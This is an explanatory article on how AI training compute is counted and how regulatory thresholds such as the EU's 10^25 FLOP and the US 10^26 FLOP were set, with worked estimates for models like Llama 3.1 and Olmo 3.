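# Counting training compute: what AI developers know, and how treaty thresholds could be drawn

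## What training compute is and why laws count it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Since 2023, governments have used training compute to decide which models fall under special rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties. A 2023 United States executive order, since withdrawn, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Several proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI use the same unit, and some would forbid training above a certain total.

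Such a number is called a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value receives closer scrutiny than anyone who does not. Making the comparison is easier than working out the total, because developers, the companies that train models, build each model in many stages and use a great deal of computation on work that never ends up in the finished product. The total therefore depends on a counting convention, which is a rule for which operations to include and how to measure them. Developers and regulators have no common convention.

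### Totals, speeds and the two passes

FLOP, a total count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, whose peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. Some rules do use speed, such as the 2023 US order, which also required reports on computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A speed threshold applies to a machine however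 it is used, but a machine below the threshold can still reach any total if it runs for long enough.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. In a forward pass, the computer converts the input tokens into numbers and multiplies them through the parameters, layer by layer, to predict the next token. During training, it then compares the prediction with the actual next token. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and computes whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and how strongly. The training program makes those small changes and moves on to the next batch of text. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

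A model performs only forward passes when it answers a customer, and also when a developer has it write practice answers or training texts for another model. This makes training compute hard to count, because the second kind of work looks exactly like ordinary use but is meant to make a model more capable.

### How developers make a model

Most leading developers publish little about the stages of their work, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of language models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the chip-hours that went into building them. The largest model, Olmo 3 Think, has 32 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

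The team began with experiments, comparing mixtures of data on small models and developing its training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. These experiments used compute but did not adjust the final model, which drew on their results but used none of their parameters. Morrison and colleagues attribute 6.85 million chip-hours to development (experiments, failed runs and trial settings at every stage) and 1.49 million to the final runs of the whole family. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar imbalance in the spending of commercial developers.

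Pre-training came next. In this long first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The team used 5.5 trillion tokens and trained for about nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then for 35 days on 1,024. All of this computation adjusts the final model. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives a total of roughly 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The team then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code. It did this twice in parallel, merged the two resulting models, and spent about a day training the merged model to handle long documents.

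For the later stages the team needed synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models. Producing it took another 4.9 million chip-hours on a different machine, the Frontier supercomputer. Frontier's AMD chips are slower for this work, so these hours are not directly comparable with those above. As part of the work, the team had a model attempt practice problems and threw out those it solved too often to learn from. Generating synthetic data uses compute but does not itself adjust the final model; that happens later, when the model is trained on the data.

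Everything after pre-training is called post-training. The first step here was fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The team did not know the best learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters), so it tried four in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, then evaluated and merged the results. Fine-tuning adjusts the final model, although a discarded trial run adjusts only a copy. The team then ran a shorter round of preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

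In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program scores them, and training updates the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the rollouts doesn't itself change the model, but Morrison and colleagues found that it took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model, where rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. A convention that counted only the updates would therefore miss most of the compute used in this stage.

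Many developers then use distillation, training a model, often a smaller and cheaper one, to imitate the outputs of another, the parent model. Training the parent and generating its outputs both use compute, but neither directly adjusts the new model's parameters. Developers can also use distillation to build a large model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. The released model benefits only indirectly from the experts' training, which was substantial.

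Training can continue after a model is released. The Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. An update like this adjusts the parameters of a model that people already use, so a regulator has to decide whether the compute from the original training counts toward the updated model's total. Preparing an update can also use compute without adjusting any parameters, for example to generate synthetic data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all the gains of that release's post-training to better synthetic data and practice environments, with no new training method.

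Most of the disagreement over counting is about steps that contribute to the final model without updating its parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, would leave out discarded experiments and any synthetic data that other models could reuse. A recital to the AI Act, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts toward the total.

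### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, using the planned size of the model and the planned amount of data. The chips are expensive, so the developer has good reason to estimate carefully. Regulators would rather know how dangerous a model is than how much compute it used, but nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, and the number of users is known only after release.

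Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that as training compute rises, a model's error in predicting text falls fairly predictably, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to do better at other tasks. This makes the measure hard to manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can tune a model to score well or badly on a particular test but, with a given design and training method, cannot cut the compute without getting a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers less of what it was meant to cover.

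Outsiders could partly check a developer's reported compute total. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it could report this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming that a reported total is right or that a developer has disclosed all its large training runs.

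The remaining attraction of a compute threshold is that large training runs are expensive, so a university group or small start-up will seldom come near it. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume what they call an optimistic rental price and cover only the main training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same case from the regulator's side, noting that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and that they do so once or twice a year. But chips get cheaper, so more firms come to exceed a fixed threshold.

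Heim and Koessler say explicitly that compute does not measure risk. It is a very crude proxy because it is linked to risk through three loose correlations: compute with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Capabilities sometimes appear to jump while the error declines smoothly. Risk also depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

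They conclude that a threshold should work as an "initial filter". A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Precautions such as tighter security can start at the threshold as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The cruder the metric, the less the duties attached to it should cost and the easier they should be to reverse. In their view, the AI Act largely fits this approach, because a developer above 10^25 may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the line.

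The argument for counting training compute has held up better than the proxy itself. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, noted that the developer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had put about 20% of its compute into post-training. They recommended counting by default whatever contributes directly to updating the final model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, since reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have both become more important. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing regime that attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model. A threshold that serves as a filter can still work if it misses some models, provided the regulator has other ways to catch them,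 but it is much less clear that a ban can work with the same gaps.

### Why a treaty needs a more exact definition

A domestic reporting rule can work with a loose definition, because a single regulator can publish guidance, question a developer and change its mind, and a mistaken count only means some paperwork for the developer. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues are relaxed about errors. They would not worry much about an overestimate that turned 2 × 10^25 FLOP into 4 × 10^25, because regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart.

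Treaty proposals attach heavier consequences to training compute than reporting rules do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. All four prohibit training above a set total, which is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Three also set a lower threshold above which a developer would need a licence or come under monitoring. The prohibitions reverse Heim and Koessler's principle, because the crudest metric now triggers the most drastic consequence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a ceiling, concedes that compute is an indirect proxy but defends it as objective and available early, so that governments can step in before uncontrollable capabilities emerge. If waiting for test results means waiting too long, a crude threshold may be the best available. But the definition of training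 compute would then determine whether a model may be trained at all, which it doesn't do under any reporting rule.

Rival states would also have to reach the same count from the same facts, without a common regulator to settle disputes. Each government would have an interest in the count that keeps its own companies below the threshold. Honest counts can differ widely even when every record is open to inspection, as with Olmo 3. Counting only its final runs gives 1.49 million chip-hours, while adding development gives 8.34 million, more than five times as much. The strictest proposal in the comparison also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so its parties would have to agree where post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues class Olmo 3's midtraining as part of building the base model, but it deliberately included instruction data and examples of reasoning to prepare for the later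 stages.

A model's training compute can fall very close to a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any given token (its active parameters), and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb, applied to the active parameters, gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. That is 3% below 10^25, a gap much smaller than the rule's margin of error. The model could fall on either side of the threshold depending on whether the total includes the experts, their rollouts and the final distillation. Under EU rules, exceeding the threshold would trigger a presumption that the developer could contest, whereas under a treaty with its ceiling at 10^25, it would mean that a state had allowed a prohibited training run.

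## How the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds were set

Neither the US executive order nor the AI Act shows how its drafters arrived at a number. The evidence consists of the legal texts, a policy paper that suggested 10^26 a few months before the order, reports on the EU negotiations, and an explanation that the European Commission gave journalists afterwards. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that the two thresholds had different purposes. The US threshold was higher than the training compute of every publicly available model and would apply only to the next generation. The EU's negotiators meant 10^25 to cover the best models that already existed.

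### The US order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, using a Korean War-era law to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were building very powerful models. He left it to the department to define which models those were. Until it did, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). Because the threshold included integer operations, a developer could not avoid reporting by training with integer instead of floating-point arithmetic. But the order did not specify which stages of development to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, interprets the threshold as applying to the sum of pre-training and post-training compute.

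For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, though it commissioned a study of the biosecurity risks from models trained on biological data.

The order's separate reporting rule for computing clusters applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, or in about a month at 40% utilisation, so the two thresholds covered projects of roughly the same size. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles it. The cluster threshold therefore meant about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or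 about 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use. The first site with 100,000 H100s, xAI's in Memphis, reached that size only in July 2024.

The order told Commerce to write regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a model that could help with cyberattacks. In the meantime, a model counted as such only if it met both tests, needing more than 10^26 operations and being trained on a cluster of that speed.

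### Where 10^26 came from

The most likely source of the 10^26 threshold is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose many authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An appendix discusses how a regulator could tell in advance which models might prove dangerous. It makes no definite recommendation but goes through some options. The simplest is to treat any broadly capable model above a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The paper later suggests exempting everything below that figure so that small and academic developers need not wonder whether the rules apply to them. A footnote estimates that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more.

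The order appeared less than four months later with the same number. The match is circumstantial evidence that the number came from the paper, since anyone looking for a round figure above the existing models could have reached 10^26 independently. The paper reported no sign that any model to date had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which was a reason to put the threshold above them all. Seven leading developers had accepted a similar distinction that July, when they gave the White House voluntary safety commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. Developers' employees therefore helped bring 10^26 into public discussion, and developers had made commitments about future models, but neither fact shows that a company chose the order's number.

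Cost may have mattered as much as the number of operations. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, starts from about the same $70 million for 10^26 operations as Heim and Koessler, then adds 50% for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", for a total of about $104 million. California's bill SB 1047 later used both measures. It covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to build, according to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press report carried by KSL. No publicly available model met both conditions at the time. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, saw this as an advantage because developers had already tested the existing models for highly hazardous capabilities.

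### Federal repeal and the state laws

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule, with quarterly reports and the same figures of 10^26 for models and 10^20 for clusters. It never made the rule final. In January 2025 the department used 10^26 again in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted sending abroad the parameters of closed models trained with more compute than that. This rule was more exact than the order about what counted as training. It counted pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but left out the collection and curation of training data.

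None of the federal uses of 10^26 described in this section is still in force. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Trump signed his own order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026) describes it as an attempt to show the government early on what frontier models can do, and as a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. But the order does not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

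The 10^26 figure survived because state legislators had adopted it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. SB 53 dropped the cost test and places the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also use 10^26. *Beyond FLOPs* (Cravath, 2026) lists revenue among several alternatives to compute, along with test scores, numbers of users and parameter counts. Combining a revenue test with a compute threshold lets a state leave the threshold unchanged without catching small firms as chips get cheaper.

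The threshold was once higher than the training compute of any available model, but some current models are now above it and others below. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would have used at least 3 × 10^26 in 2025.

### The EU negotiations

The EU's 10^25 threshold emerged late in negotiations that had nearly collapsed. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against this approach on 10 November 2023, and the future of the whole Act became uncertain. The Council, which represents the member states, favoured "mandatory self-regulation" through codes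 of conduct.

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) links the three governments' stance to pressure from domestic AI companies. Verdict reports that France and Germany argued that strict rules could kill off European competitors, and it names France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the Act should regulate products built with AI rather than the underlying models. In a statement on 9 December, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) countered that every developer, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could afford to comply. He cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which put the expected cost of compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for a model trained with 10^24 operations.

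The compromise was to split the models into two tiers, with light duties for most and stricter ones for a few. With the last round of talks due on 6 December, France, Germany and Italy were still not backing the approach of Spain, which held the Council's presidency, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that negotiators had provisionally agreed to classify any model above 10^25 operations as "systemic" automatically. An annex would list other criteria for designating models, such as parameters and number of business users. The political agreement followed on 8 December.

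A high threshold probably appealed to both sides because it gave Parliament binding duties for the largest models and gave the three governments light treatment for almost everyone else. This explanation is an inference, and it remains unclear who first proposed 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that whether to regulate foundation models at all was among the most heavily lobbied questions in the talks, but that does not establish that any company, American or European, influenced the number.

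The closest thing to a drafter's account came a few days later, when the Commission briefed journalists. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, officials indicated that the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, and called it an initial threshold that the Commission could update. They also claimed that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to any particular model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are difficult to reconcile, because it is hard to set a threshold that captures current frontier models without asking whether it covers the best-known ones. Possibly the figure came from technical staff and the politicians accepted it without going into the details. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act rules* covered the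 same briefing and called it "completely unclear" whom the stricter rules were for.

Part of the difficulty was that the developers of the leading models had not published their totals. Hacker put ChatGPT and Google's Bard at about 10^24 operations, and GPT-4 and Gemini higher. Figures collected by Erben and colleagues allow a rough estimate for GPT-4. Its training reportedly used about 25,000 A100 chips, with a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second. If the run lasted two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation, the ranges they consider typical, the total was between 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 operations. Most of that range is above 10^25, so the EU's figure is consistent with a threshold set just below GPT-4 and with the Commission's explanation, but this doesn't show that anyone in the negotiations made the same calculation.

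The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house scientific service, had supported work on the Act since 2020, but it began its internal study of the technical questions in the chapter on general-purpose models only after the December deal. Erben and colleagues, writing for the JRC in 2025, could say only that 10^25 was "likely" set to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the time.

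If the threshold was also meant to spare European developers, it may have failed almost immediately. In March 2024, Clark guessed that Mistral's new model, Mistral Large, exceeded it. He estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, and that many companies had already spent more than that on a training run, while very few had spent $100 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

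### A fixed number for a moving frontier

Under the EU's legal standard, a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this standard. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Unless the provider rebuts the presumption, it must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so the 10^25 threshold falls further behind it.

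Article 51(3) is meant to deal with this by allowing the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty to update the threshold when necessary, not just an option.

Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that the regulator would not have the capacity to evaluate them all thoroughly. They thought a compute threshold worked best for picking out the ten to twenty most advanced models. By their figures, compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier in December 2023 would have had to rise eight- to elevenfold by mid-2025 to stay there, so the proposed tenfold increase would have done little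 more than restore the original position. If growth has continued at the same rate, 10^26 would now be well out of date too.

They also forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, the intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. The low end would be a demanding but manageable caseload for a regulator, while at the high end the threshold would exclude very few models. A forecast that uncertain is a poor basis for planning a regulator's staff. Even the low estimate supports raising the threshold, though, because 25 is more than the ten to twenty models the authors wanted to cover.

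There is also a reasonable argument for lowering the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested reducing it over time, by a formula based on test results, to keep pace with better training methods. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this argument, but note that the regulator has limited capacity and that society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once risky. The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. It should fall as methods improve if the law is meant to cover every model capable of a given amount of harm, but rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the second purpose, but its stated concern is systemic risk, which a model can still pose after a rival overtakes it.

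A formula could update the threshold automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could then reveal or withhold information to move the threshold, and would find it harder to plan. They recommend reviews twice a year in their summary, but later in the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

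So far the Commission appears to have kept 10^25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

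The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, and lists no new compute threshold among the main amendments. The threshold that negotiators set in December 2023 apparently still applied when the Commission's powers to enforce those duties took effect in August 2026.

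### Whether compute still tracks capability

Updating the number would help only if training compute remains a reasonable guide to what a model can do, which critics doubted early on. In a July 2024 paper quoted in the Associated Press report, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's non-profit research arm, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and called the existing thresholds shortsighted. Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, told the AP that the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. He thought scrutiny of a model should depend on its effect on society, and a widely used product can do harm even if its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

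Epoch AI later made a more technical case in an article written with contributors to a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, a developer with an interest in the outcome. When negotiators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model, so a single total was a fair summary of how a developer had made the model. The article lists three issues that have since weakened the connection between training compute and the resulting model.

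First, some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch argues that the scores would have barely changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead.

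The comparison is suggestive, but training alone may not explain the whole gain, because o1-high also spends more computation on each answer. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute or confirmed which model o1 started from. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which would have raised a regulator's count of training operations by only about 20% over pre-training.

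Epoch's second issue is work outside the usual categories of pre-training and post-training. Examples include distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of responses to train a reward model, and the quality of its scores strongly affects what the main model learns, yet most counts leave this compute out. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

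The third concerns what happens after training. Developers can make a model more capable without training it further by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a coding environment, and by improving those tools. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which makes Claude models much more capable as coding assistants.

A better counting convention could, in principle, deal with the second issue by including the missing work, but it would not help much with the other two. Even a correct total for R1-Zero would be a poor measure of how much the model had improved, and no count of training operations can include tools added later. Epoch therefore doubts that periodic updates to the thresholds will be enough. It suggests combining compute with tests of what models can do, or regulating particular applications or whole companies instead.

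Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. Epoch itself grants that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets. That is almost enough to justify using a threshold as an initial filter. In a 2024 reply to critics, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted. But he called it "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing.

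The defence would fail if developers could keep making old models much more capable with small amounts of extra training. Erben and colleagues concluded that this would defeat compute-based governance entirely, though in 2025 they saw no sign of it. Epoch's figures instead showed that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, fast enough that it could soon make up most of the total for frontier models. If large gains come to require large amounts of post-training, total compute will become a better guide to capability again, provided the law counts post-training.

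## How the operations in a training run are measured

Developers estimate training compute either from the model's design and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Neither method gives an exact figure. Erben and colleagues point out that chip drivers, compilers and instruction sets all affect the count, so any rule has to allow for some approximation. Four published sets of rules are meant to standardise the estimates. They use mostly the same arithmetic and differ much more in which work they count.

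### Four sets of counting rules

The oldest is *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum proposes counting the operations that go into the finished model and leaving out those that do not make it more capable. The brief is not binding, even on the Forum's members.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a workshop paper by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), takes the opposite approach. It proposes counting all the compute a developer uses in producing the final system, because each exclusion gives developers a way to hide compute. The main exemptions are for openly available resources that the developer got for free and for work done only to reduce risks to society. The paper also calls for a separate threshold for cost and an itemised report justifying every estimate and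 exemption. Both this paper and the Forum's brief come from interested parties. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which also funded his two co-authors.

The framework by Erben and colleagues is advice from outside experts and not the Commission's own position. It has three rules:

- Developers include by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. This covers work that produces training material tailored to the model's current state.
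- They estimate the total by both methods and report the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together.
- They need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks.

Only the European Commission's rules carry practical legal weight. They form an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. The annex defines training compute in two ways, so the same model can have two official totals. The first definition is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission's indicative figure for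 this is 10^23 FLOP. For the 10^25 threshold, developers generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the 10^23 figure as current in July 2026. It also dated the guidelines to 2026, so either the date is a mistake or the Commission has reissued them.

### Counting from the model's design

In a forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number, and the program adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass does two calculations of the same size for each parameter. One works out how the parameter should change, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. This adds four operations, for a total of six. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore:

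C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because the company published the figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. The formula gives:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

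The team reports the same total.

The factor of six depends on a convention about what counts as one operation. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single step. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, counts that step as two operations, to match how manufacturers state chip speeds. Some sources count it as one, which halves the total. A treaty that specified a number of operations without specifying the convention would leave room to dispute a training run's total by a factor of two.

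The factor also changes if a developer freezes part of a model, for example to add image recognition without disturbing the language ability. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter, because the program still carries the error back through it but does not calculate a change to it. The formula's other omissions are small, because nearly all the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. The Frontier Model Forum lists several other steps that developers may ignore, such as normalising values between layers.

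### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during training, the European Commission has developers apply the formula to each period separately and add up the results. If they mix chip types, they use a weighted average of the chips' peak speeds.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of pre-training. At 40%, the total is:

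30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 16% more than the design-based figure. The reported range of utilisation gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations. Part of the difference arises because the simple formula omits some of the work of training on long texts. The chip-hours may also include some later training and time lost to restarts, though Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures lowered Llama's utilisation by only about 1%.

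### Where the two methods part

Llama is a fairly good case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The standard deviation was 0.68, so for some models the gap was much larger. Their geometric mean falls between the two figures, about 1.18 times the lower one in the average case. (An annex to the study calls for the harmonic mean instead, but for two numbers that far apart the results differ by only about 1%.)

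Averaging the two estimates gives the regulator one number but doesn't show which estimate was wrong. If a developer has put the wrong number of tokens into the formula, part of that error remains in the average. The proposal's requirement to report both figures is more useful, because a large gap between them gives the regulator a reason to ask questions.

Utilisation is the least certain quantity in the calculation. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues use a wider range, so an estimate based on an assumed value can easily be wrong by a factor of two. One of the European Commission's worked examples appears to have this problem. It assumes 50% utilisation for an unnamed model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the design formula, a model that small would need about 108 trillion training tokens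 to reach that total, three times the largest figure the annex gives for any other model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, another model of the same size. The chips probably either ran at far below 50% utilisation or spent many of those hours on something else.

Measuring utilisation removes the guesswork, but the measurement can depend on the design-based count. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 calculates utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model's design requires by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. If a developer understated the number of parameters, this figure would fall in proportion, and a hardware estimate that used it would give the same wrong answer as the design-based count. Comparing the two is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from another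 source, such as similar training runs.

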